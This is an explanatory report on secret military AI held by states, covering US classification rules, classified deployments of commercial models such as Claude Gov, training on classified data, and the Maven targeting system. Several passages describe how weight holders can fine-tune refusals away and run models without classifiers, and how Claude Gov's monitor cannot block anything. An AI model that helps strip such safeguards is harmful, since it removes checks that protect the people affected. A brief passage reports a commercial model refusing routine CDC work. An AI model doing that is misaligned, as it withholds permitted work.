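# Secret military AI held by states: what is known, who can hold it to account, and what it does to strategic stability

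## What counts as a secret military AI system

A military AI system is software built around an artificial intelligence model and used by a state's armed forces or intelligence services. Such systems sort intelligence, suggest targets, help staff officers plan, and look for weak points in computer networks. Many are decision-support systems, which gather, rank or recommend while a person formally makes the decision. A system is secret when the state withholds some important fact about it from the public: that it exists, what it can do, or what the state does with it.

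Much military AI is not secret. The US Department of Defense, which officials have called the Department of War in executive-branch documents since 2025, runs an unclassified AI platform for its staff, GenAI.mil. The department reported more than 1.3 million users in a May 2026 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

Most of the terms below are American because the United States publishes many of its secrecy rules. Other states also classify information but use different names, so the concepts apply to them more readily than the terms do.

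### Models, weights and refusals

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The function can be written as f(x, w), where x is the input, such as a question with some documents attached, and w is the weights. The output might be an answer, a translation or a label on an image.

Training sets the model's weights, w. A developer feeds the model large amounts of text or images, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. Training a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its day, takes a large data centre and a great deal of money. Running the model is separate and costs much less. The user supplies x and the computer calculates the output, but w does not change. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on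 narrower data, which changes w again and so alters the information an existing model can provide or how it behaves.

How easily a secret can be protected depends a lot on whether it goes into a model's input (x) or its weights (w). If an analyst pastes a secret report into a prompt, the model can summarise it without storing any of it in the weights. Logs and saved conversations might keep a copy, but those are ordinary files that security officers know how to guard or erase. If a developer trains the model on the report, nobody can identify which weights store it or be sure of removing it, and the model may repeat parts of it to any user who asks in the right way.

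A model's weights are a file, so anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without asking the company that made it. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish their weights, and these models are called open-weight.

Whoever holds a model's weights can control whether it refuses requests. Commercial models decline certain requests, such as for help with making a weapon. Part of that behaviour is stored in the weights, because the developer rewards the model for declining during training. The rest comes from separate programs, usually called classifiers, that scan inputs and outputs and block some of them. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes both layers in the company's classified work. OpenAI undertakes not to supply models without safety training, and it runs and updates the classifiers itself, in a cloud-only deployment.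 A state that held the weights itself could fine-tune the refusals away and run the model without classifiers.

### Levels, networks and special access

American officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the harm they expect from a leak. Under the executive order on classification, reproduced on govinfo, information is Secret if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "serious damage" to national security, and Top Secret if the expected damage is "exceptionally grave". To read classified information, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a reason to know that particular information.

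Computers also need approval to handle secret data. A classified network is a government network, cut off from the public internet, on which officials may handle such data. When the Pentagon rents cloud computing, it grades each service by Impact Level, a scale that combines the sensitivity of the data with the harm that would follow if someone stole it, corrupted it or made it unavailable. The Pentagon's information systems agency, DISA, sets out the rules in its *DoD Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025). Levels 2, 4 and 5 are for unclassified data of increasing sensitivity, and Level 6 is for classified data up to Secret. Level 6 users connect through SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret traffic, or another approved circuit. The provider must dedicate the entire Level 6 infrastructure to government work and keep it separate from its other systems, but DISA still expects the service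 to be "an exact or close copy" of what the same company sells commercially.

DISA does not define an Impact Level 7. For anything above Secret, it refers readers to the intelligence agencies' own cloud services. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Impact Level 7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". The Pentagon nevertheless uses the term in its press releases. Outsiders who read that a model will run at Impact Level 7 learn that it will be near very sensitive data, but they cannot look up the required safeguards, whereas they can for Level 6.

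A special access program protects information more strictly than is normal for its classification level. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022), which covers the intelligence agencies' equivalent, stresses that such a program is a compartment within a classification level, not a higher level. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) allows the Pentagon to create one when the threat to the information is exceptional and ordinary protection is not enough, or when a statute requires it. Officials approve access person by person and keep the number of people to the minimum necessary. The directive also bars contractors from giving program material to members of Congress or their staff without approval from the Pentagon's central office for these programs. This rule bears directly on AI because companies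 make most of the models.

The Federation of American Scientists, which has long tracked government secrecy, sorts the Pentagon's special access programs by sensitivity. Officials may admit that an acknowledged program exists, but the existence of an unacknowledged one is classified. Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project, was once unacknowledged. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not start either kind of program until it has notified the defence committees in Congress and thirty days have passed.

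For waived programs, the Secretary of Defense may leave information out of the committees' reports, case by case, on finding that including it would harm national security, but must then give it to the chairman and ranking minority member of each defence committee. FAS puts the audience at eight people, which fits two from each of four full committees. *AFPD16-7* (2017), an Air Force policy directive, also includes committee staff directors and the leaders of the intelligence committees. It is unclear whether the annual reports are still required. An editorial note in the U.S. Code marks the duty to send them as ended after 2021, but the 2024 directive still has Pentagon staff coordinating reports to meet congressional requirements. The Code has no such note for the thirty-day notice.

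Whether any frontier model sits inside a waived program, the public has no way to tell.

### Three ways to hold a model

A hosted model is a commercial model that a state runs, unchanged, on a classified network. In its defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to apply the intelligence agencies' AI policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models "hosted in classified environments" (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*). The secrets are in the inputs to a hosted model. Its weights are the same as those paying customers use, or close to them, so outsiders who test the commercial version learn something about the classified one.

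An adapted model is a commercial model that someone has trained further on secret data, so its weights, w, contain secrets. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where AI companies could do this training. Until then, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, models could be used to process classified data but not trained on it. The plan was to try the method on unclassified data first. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the classified data, and company staff would need clearances to see any of it.

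Training a model on an agency's secrets makes it hard to keep them compartmentalized. Existing rules prevent an analyst who works on Iraq from reading reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology, which the analyst has no need to see. If every analyst's assistant has been trained on all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window", said Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company (Fortune, 2026). An agency could train a separate model for each compartment, but that would multiply the cost and lose much of the benefit of pooling the data. A hosted model avoids the problem because ordinary access controls can still determine which documents reach each user's prompt.

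In practice, it can be hard to tell a hosted model from an adapted one. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described early deployments of "military-tuned frontier AI models". A company can tune a model on field manuals and other unclassified military text, so a model described this way may or may not have been trained on secrets. Smaller firms do similar work with open-weight models. Defense One (2026) quotes an account of startups that, rather than compete with OpenAI on training, offer "secure fine-tuning" and narrower models for surveillance or command, some meant for troops who cannot count on reaching a data centre. The argument for these models is that soldiers are better served by a model 85% as capable that runs where they are than by a better one they cannot reach.

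Finally, a state can commission its own model, trained from scratch, and hold the weights itself. "State-built" is a loose description, since private firms usually do the building. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that defence contractors make many of the US government's military systems. Unlike the other cases, a state-built model has no commercial counterpart, so outsiders would have far less evidence for judging it. It might be modest, such as a program that picks out vehicles in satellite images, or it might in principle be a frontier model that no outsider has ever tested.

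### Existence, capability, use

A state can hide a system's existence, capability, or use, and it often hides one while disclosing another. Intelligence agencies have worked this way for decades. The Congressional Research Service notes that many of their restricted programs have unclassified names, some of them well known. Only the substance of these programs is classified, while for others the name is also secret.

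AI contracts have also been public in name and secret in substance. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight firms, naming each one, to put their AI on its classified networks. It mentioned "lawful operational use" and help with decisions but described no particular operation. Two months later Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter to the Secretary of Defense that Congress and the public still had no meaningful details of how the Pentagon planned to use the tools or how it had tested them, and she asked for the contracts (Warren 2026). The agreements were therefore public, and the models' capabilities were partly public through their commercial versions, but how the military used them was secret.

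The reverse can happen as well. The victim of a cyberattack sees a use, and may never learn what tool the attacker had.

Capability differs from the other two when the system is an AI model. The designers of a missile know roughly how far it will fly, but the developers of a frontier model have to test it to find out what it can do, and they keep learning more after release. A state may therefore be hiding a capability that it has measured badly, or a model that can do things nobody in the program has noticed.

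An office can also keep information from the public without classifying it, by no longer publishing it. The Pentagon's central AI office was called the Chief Digital and AI Office until November 2026, when it became the Super Intelligence Office, and its website changed along with its name. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts were urging the Pentagon to share more about the new office, as its predecessor had done. Unclassified information is easier to request, but the person asking has to know that it exists.

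### Accountability and strategic stability

Secrecy about military AI worries people for two rather different reasons, and each has its own term.

Accountability means that someone outside the chain of action can learn what was done, demand reasons, and impose consequences. All three are required. Senator Warren demanded reasons in a letter with ten numbered questions and a deadline, but a single senator's letter cannot force a reply. A commander who reviews a subordinate's strike may learn everything and punish severely, but is still inside the chain of action, so the review is internal control and not accountability under this definition. People disagree about whether such control is good enough. AI makes it especially hard to learn what was done, because an overseer who gets past the classification may then face a model whose reasoning is hard to inspect. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks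 calls this combination of secrecy and opacity the double black box.

Strategic stability is a condition in which no major power sees an advantage in striking first or in racing to build arms. In a crisis, attacking first gains little and waiting is tolerable if each side has a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. Between crises, stability holds when neither side thinks it must keep building to stay safe. Either kind of stability can fail without the other. For example, two states with secure second-strike forces may still race, each adding weapons out of fear of what the other will have in ten years, even though neither wants to attack today.

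Patell and Guest recall that at points in the Cold War the United States shaped its nuclear forces for strategic stability rather than to win a nuclear war. The word "sees" in the definition matters for hidden AI because a rival acts on what it believes. A false belief that the other side has a dangerous secret system could push it towards a first strike or an arms race, just as a true one could.

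Accountability and strategic stability can conflict. Accountability calls for telling citizens and legislators more, but rivals also learn whatever a government tells its citizens.

### Grades of evidence

The evidence for claims about secret systems varies widely in quality. The strongest is official text, meaning statutes, directives, published contracts and press releases. It is good evidence of what a government has committed to in writing and what it wants known. But it can be accurate and still contain little information, like the promise in the May announcement to "streamline data synthesis".

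An on-record statement comes from a named person who can be held accountable for it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on television that relying on any one AI supplier was irresponsible. His statement is solid evidence of the department's stated policy, but weaker evidence about the quarrel with Anthropic, the supplier he evidently had in mind, because he was a party to it.

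Press reports from unnamed sources rank below that. For example, the account of plans to train models on classified data rests on a single defence official. Such reports are sometimes the only way an important fact becomes public, and readers have to judge them by the number of sources, the outlet's record, and whether anyone later confirms or denies them. A Breaking Defense article from May 2026 contained all three grades: the Pentagon's announcement, Michael's remarks, and the statement that the National Security Agency was "reportedly" using Mythos, an Anthropic model not yet publicly released.

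Inference is the weakest grade of evidence. An analyst draws a conclusion from budgets, job advertisements, purchases of computer chips, or simply what the technology would allow, without a document or witness to confirm it. For example, an analyst might read that a model is "military-tuned" and conclude that it was trained on secret files, or reason that a state which could build a hidden frontier model has probably done so. Some of these inferences will turn out to be right, but a well-kept secret and a programme that never existed leave much the same public record, so a lack of public evidence is a poor guide to whether a programme exists.

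## How classified models differ from commercial ones

Anthropic's Claude is the best-documented commercial model on a classified network because the company and the Pentagon went to court over limits on its use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, lists the undisputed facts. Many of them come from Anthropic's own declarations about its product and so call for some caution. But government lawyers, who had every reason to attack the company's account of who controls a deployed model, eventually conceded it. OpenAI's account of its classified agreement, published on 28 February 2026 and expanded on 2 March, has not been tested in court.

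### From the company to the network

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. The public learned of the models in June, when Anthropic posted *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* on its website. The company wrote that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them. A source told Nextgov/FCW that the models could operate in top-secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

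Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, filed on 9 March 2026, describes Claude Gov as a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks", so its weights differ from those of the commercial models. Anthropic says it built the Claude Gov models on feedback from agencies and does not mention training them on classified data, which places Claude Gov somewhere between a hosted model and an adapted one. Someone who tests the commercial Claude learns a good deal about Claude Gov, but learns least about the behaviour that the fine-tuning changed, which is probably what a critic would most want to test.

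A company has to qualify before it can deliver anything. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Separately, in June 2025, officials authorised Claude for cloud services at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover unclassified data. Each new model also needs its own approval. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test its security, give it prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to questions and requests that result from them.

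Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it supplies the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The weights are then frozen and cannot be patched like ordinary software. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, and the Pentagon has to approve it and install it as a replacement.

OpenAI says it stays more involved. It runs its own classifiers in the cloud and does not install its models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are supposed to stay "in the loop", though OpenAI does not explain what they can see or stop. Some of these arrangements may still have been plans when OpenAI published them. Two months later, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some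 of them were still settling the details.

A newly installed model contains no government secrets, so it needs documents, usually supplied through retrieval. A search program looks through the files a user is allowed to see, picks out the passages that seem relevant, and adds them to the prompt with the question. On classified networks, much of this software belongs to contractors other than the model's developer. When Anthropic announced its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, it credited Palantir, whose software combines military data, with building Claude into "mission workflows" on those networks.

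The quality of the answers then depends on how much the search program can reach. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) gave the armed services 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data and how to access it, "across all classification levels". In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to set up shared exchanges of data and models, accessible from several separately secured networks. Both orders make the models more useful, but they also make access controls more important. A file with the wrong permissions used to be exposed only to someone who went looking for it, whereas a search program will find it for anyone who asks a related question.

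### Refusals and usage terms

Commercial models' refusals can obstruct legitimate government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Intelligence analysts would presumably encounter refusals far more often, because they routinely read documents marked Secret, and a commercial customer who pastes in such a document may well have stolen it.

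The commercial Claude has several protections against misuse, and Anthropic altered each of them for government users. Anthropic trains the commercial model to decline some requests, but says Claude Gov will "refuse less" when it handles classified material. The commercial service also has separate safeguards that monitor for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene while it is happening. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

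Anthropic's written usage policy is looser as well. By January 2026 the version for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations (attacks on other people's networks). It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two limits that led to the lawsuit. These limits were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

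OpenAI says that other laboratories have cut back their technical safeguards for national-security customers and rely mainly on usage policies, while its own classifiers let it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. But its contract has more permissive wording, allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons that rely heavily on existing law and policy. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI's prohibitions are therefore softer than Anthropic's were, but if its description is right, it has some means of enforcing them, which Anthropic almost entirely lacked.

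These controls may not survive in their present form. The June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security tells agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without government approval. The White House left open whether a classifier that blocks a soldier's request counts as preventing use.

### What the developer loses sight of

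On a commercial service, the developer can study how people use its model, find the questions the model gets wrong, notice customers trying to misuse it, and use what it learns to train the next version. On the Pentagon's networks, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or turn it off. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch". Pentagon officials had earlier justified their measures against the company by saying it might disable or tamper with Claude during a war, but their lawyers had backed away from that argument by August.

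A supplier's lack of access to its classified model protects the government from the supplier, but it also deprives the supplier of evidence about its product. If Claude Gov regularly mistranslated an idiom in a dialect that matters to intercept analysts, thousands of prompts on a secret network could show the pattern, but Anthropic would learn of it only if someone noticed and chose to report it. The company told the court that its government customers had given it only positive feedback about performance. That might mean the model works very well, or equally that people who saw it fail had no easy way to tell Anthropic.

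Secrecy keeps Anthropic from knowing what people ask of the model and the Pentagon from knowing how Anthropic trained it. Anyone who later tries to find out why the model gave a particular answer in a particular operation will need information from both organisations.

### From reading secrets to learning them

The models discussed so far read secret documents but do not retain them. The plan that MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 would train models on secret material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* calls the plan the first known sign that makers of language models might train them on classified data. According to the article, earlier contracts covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

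Retrieval has limits that training might overcome. A prompt holds only so much text, and the search program may select the wrong passages. An analyst who does not know that a relevant report exists may never ask the question that would retrieve it. A model trained on many years of reports could learn patterns that no single document states, like the abbreviations a foreign army uses or what a certain radar looks like when its crew is about to move it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that training would help in situations resembling past events that never became public.

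This is plausible, but nobody has published a measurement of it. The Pentagon's plan to start with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, suggests that its officials did not know how large the benefit would be. Each new model replaces the old one, so an agency that wants to keep up with the frontier would also have to repeat its secret training with every switch, perhaps every few months. Documents in a search index can be used with the next model without retraining.

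The danger comes from the way training works. A language model learns by predicting text. For a document made up of the words x₁, x₂, …, x_T, training adjusts the weights w to reduce

L(w) = −[log p(x₁; w) + log p(x₂ | x₁; w) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁; w)],

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the next word after seeing the words before it. L falls as the model comes to find the document less surprising. Say, to invent an example, that a secret report gives twelve knots as the speed at which a new foreign submarine becomes easy to hear. Training on the report makes "twelve" a likelier answer to a question about that submarine. It does so for every user, since the formula has no term for who is asking.

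A secret can reach uncleared staff in this way without anyone stealing or forwarding a file. Aalok Mehta, who has led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, described this problem to MIT Technology Review. The information probably wouldn't reach the public, since only the military would use the model.

Every available defence against a model leaking classified information has a drawback. A filter can search the model's output for sensitive phrases, but it will miss paraphrases and conclusions that reveal the underlying fact. An agency can train the model to refuse, but this hides the information without removing it, and users have found ways around refusals since the first chatbots. The safest rule is to classify the model at the level of the most secret information it has learned and admit only users cleared for all of it. This protects the data but excludes most of the people the training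 was meant to help.

The public record does not show whether such training has begun in the United States. Claude Gov shows that companies have fine-tuned models for classified work, but not that they have used secret data to do it. The June memorandum permits such training by allowing agencies to use "commercially or internally customized" AI where an off-the-shelf product will not do. If the tests on unclassified data went well, training on secret data could have started by now without outsiders knowing.

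### Models that states train themselves

In March 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, had trained a language model on phone calls and text messages it had intercepted from Palestinians. One reason was that commercial models at the time had learned mostly formal written Arabic, and the unit wanted one that understood the spoken dialects. The evidence that the project existed is fairly good, because the reporters relied on a former officer's public talk about it as well as on unnamed sources. It was unclear whether the unit had put the model into service.

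China's best-known case is less secret because the researchers published it. Reuters reported in November 2024 that a team including members of the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science had built a model called ChatBIT from an early version of Llama, whose weights the American company Meta gives away. The team fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount by the standards of language models. Meta's licence forbade military use, but that made no practical difference once the weights were public. ChatBIT shows that Chinese military researchers can adapt an open-weight model, which few people doubted, but it reveals little about what the Chinese military runs on its own networks.

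France's armed forces ministry gets its general-purpose models from Mistral, the leading French AI company. A framework agreement announced in January 2026 gives the armed services access to them on infrastructure that France controls. The ministry also has its own classified supercomputer for AI, so it could train models on secret data without depending on an American cloud.

Even the American nuclear weapons laboratories, which own some of the largest supercomputers in the world, have turned to companies for general-purpose AI. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. In July 2025, Anthropic announced that Livermore would make Claude available to more than 10,000 scientists and staff, and listed nuclear deterrence among the areas of research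 Claude would support.

None of these is publicly known to be a frontier model that a state trained from scratch. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the US government buys AI on a vast scale but did not invent it and "cannot replicate" it. Nguyen was in a position to know about secret work at the NSA, at least until leaving, and could not have disclosed it. Even so, the statement is hard to reconcile with the possibility that the agency secretly has a better model than the commercial ones.

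### Behind the public or ahead of it

The clearest official evidence that agencies lag behind is the White House's memorandum of 5 June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*. In it the president gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures and bring in the most advanced models from several vendors, thereby "closing the capability gap" between the public and the national-security workforce. Governments rarely admit to such a gap, but the White House had some motive to exaggerate this one, since it blamed the bureaucracy of previous administrations.

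Deployment dates point the same way. The Pentagon's January strategy made it a primary test for buying AI that vendors can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Even if vendors meet that target, the public will usually get new models first. In practice, the wait has been longer. ChatGPT was due on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. It arrived nearly two months late, on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Classified systems may not face the same delay. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that users of Maven, Palantir's system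 for fusing intelligence, had already seen the newer versions of ChatGPT and preferred them to Claude.

In the same month, an unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer matched four hours of work on government systems. The remark has become a common illustration of the gap, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how strong the models are. The official was talking about GenAI.mil, which is unclassified, and complained that it offered no way to connect other software to the model, no way to build agents that carry out tasks on their own, and no access to email. The same model might have closed most of the gap if it had been connected to the official's email.

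The main argument that the government is ahead is that it can get early access to commercial models. On 2 June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, officials are to build classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the NSA decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

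The government's head start over the public can be longer than the 30 days people often cite, because those days come before trusted partners, such as companies that defend critical infrastructure, get the model. If partners have it for k days before general release, the government's head start is as much as 30 + k days, and the order puts no limit on k.

Developers can decline to hand over a model but, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, they cannot refuse to have the NSA assess it, and they may not learn the result. Outsiders cannot tell how much the government uses the arrangement. The companies that attended a White House meeting in the summer agreed to the framework, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration would not publish the framework's text, thresholds or list of partners. In late August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy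 director, said, "We want access to all the models", but did not say whether any company had yet supplied one early. The order also says that access will come with limits on use, so receiving a model for testing does not automatically allow the NSA to use it against a foreign network.

Anthropic's Mythos is the one good example of the government using a model that the public could not. Anthropic judged it too good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws to release, and briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the NSA has since experimented with versions of Mythos, both to test the defences of American military networks and to judge how well they find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

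In that case, Anthropic held the lead, and the NSA depended on the company for access to it. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls. The lead lasted only months, because OpenAI and other developers released models with similar abilities.

Secret data and specialised tools could give agencies a more durable advantage. The NSA says it has used AI in some form for decades. An agency that combines a commercial model with software flaws it has kept secret, or with recordings nobody else has, may be able to do things the public cannot do with the same model. This is an inference, since agencies do not publish such results, but it would not require a hidden breakthrough, and I would be surprised if no agency had done it. It is likely that most government staff work with older or more restricted AI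 than they could buy for themselves, while some specialists, especially in cyber operations, have tools and data well beyond anything on sale.

### Two precedents from cryptography

Secret agencies have led the public in a technical field before. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Three years later a colleague, Clifford Cocks, found a practical method. The receiver picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product, n = pq. Anyone can turn a message m into the coded number

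c = mⁿ mod n,

the remainder when mⁿ is divided by n. Turning c back into m is easy for someone who knows p and q and, as far as anyone knew, hopeless for someone who does not. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a scheme of which Cocks's is a special case, and it became a foundation of internet security. GCHQ admitted its priority only in 1997.

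The NSA kept a longer lead in code-breaking, at least sixteen years in the case of differential cryptanalysis. This method attacks a cipher by encrypting many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen pattern and comparing the outputs. If some output difference turns up more often than chance would predict, this reveals information about the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir made the method public in 1990. They found that the Data Encryption Standard, the cipher the US government had adopted in the 1970s, was oddly resistant to it. Don Coppersmith of IBM, one of the cipher's designers, explained in 1994 that the team had known of the attack by 1974, had built the cipher to withstand it, and had kept quiet after talking to the NSA, which also knew of it.

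GCHQ was about six years ahead of Diffie and Hellman, but it is not known to have gained much from this, since the method was awkward on the computers of the day. The NSA's knowledge shaped a cipher that banks around the world used. Academics could see that someone had chosen certain tables inside the cipher for unexplained reasons. They correctly inferred that the NSA knew something they didn't, but many suspected it had deliberately weakened the cipher, when the tables in fact made it stronger.

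Both secrets were ideas. A handful of mathematicians could find them, write them down in a few pages and lock the pages in a safe, and the agencies lost their lead only when outsiders had the same ideas. A general AI model needs ideas too, but it also needs an enormous amount of computing. A common rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations in a training run at

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of words, or fragments of words, in the training text. Take a model with a trillion weights trained on 20 trillion fragments, which gives C ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 9,500 years. Finishing in 100 days takes some 35,000 chips, and that is for one successful run, without the failed experiments before it.

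An agency would find it hard to hide 35,000 chips. It has to buy them from one of very few manufacturers, find tens of megawatts of electricity, and hire engineers whom companies pay extremely well, and a rival might notice signs of any of these. The June memorandum suggests that American agencies do not yet have what they need. The president asked for a plan to give them "adequate access to advanced computing resources", including new high-security facilities for AI. If the government builds these facilities, the argument from cost will weaken, because a large secret training run could then take place at a publicly known site that outsiders cannot inspect.

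The argument is also weaker for anything short of a complete model. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of the original training, so an agency can fairly easily hide a narrow advantage in code-breaking or image analysis. A secret discovery about training methods would more closely resemble the cryptographic cases. If it cut the computing tenfold, the example above would need 3,500 chips, a much easier purchase to disguise. A state might not have to train anything itself. A company could build a model in a data centre that appears in its annual report and let one agency use it without telling anyone else that the model exists. Anthropic announced Mythos, but another company, or Anthropic on another occasion, might keep a model secret.

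## What is publicly known about military use

The United States has the fullest public record of military AI use, largely because its officials are proud of one system and readily discuss it. Public information about Israel's use comes mostly from soldiers who spoke to journalists anonymously, about China's from purchasing notices, and about Russia's from the wreckage of drones. The longer list of known American uses is therefore no reason to think that the American military uses more AI than China's.

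### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied early algorithms but decided to withdraw after its employees protested in 2018. According to Lawfare, the company's algorithms kept supporting operations in Afghanistan until its contract ended in 2019. Most people now use "Maven" to mean the Maven Smart System, a map-based program that Palantir later built to bring the results together.

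The best public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Katrina Manson's 2026 book about the project. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources for its version of Maven in 2024 and has added more since. The data in such a system includes drone video, satellite radar images, intercepted signals and written documents.

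In the demonstrations, computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in the video, and an analyst confirms or corrects each label. A user can then select a target and see which aircraft or other weapons could hit it, compared by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

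A person therefore decides whether the label is right, whether to strike, and which weapon to use. Pentagon officials stress that Maven cannot select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. By that account, Maven is a decision-support system. The public does not know how long people spend on each decision. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds on average, but this rate does not measure review time, because many teams work at once and planners can prepare targets in advance.

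Evidence about Maven's performance is thinner and mostly comes from people with a stake in the system. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. That comparison measures how fast the soldiers worked, but not how accurately. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since, but the Pentagon has not published newer figures showing by how much.

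Use of the system has grown quickly. Palantir says the number of users doubles every six months. Starting from the reported 20,000 in May 2025, that gives

20,000 × 2^(8/6) ≈ 50,000

in January 2026 and about 127,000 in September. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave figures of about 50,000 for January and "over 100,000" for September (Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so the company's claim is roughly right. Every American regional command uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In a memo of 9 March obtained by DefenseScoop (2026), the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made it a program of record, which means that it gets its own stable place in the budget.

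We know much less about the strikes Maven has contributed to, and its role in them may become public only long afterwards. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. The American military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi (2026) points out in *Maven's dawn* that Maven's part in the raid became public only with Manson's book, almost seven years later.

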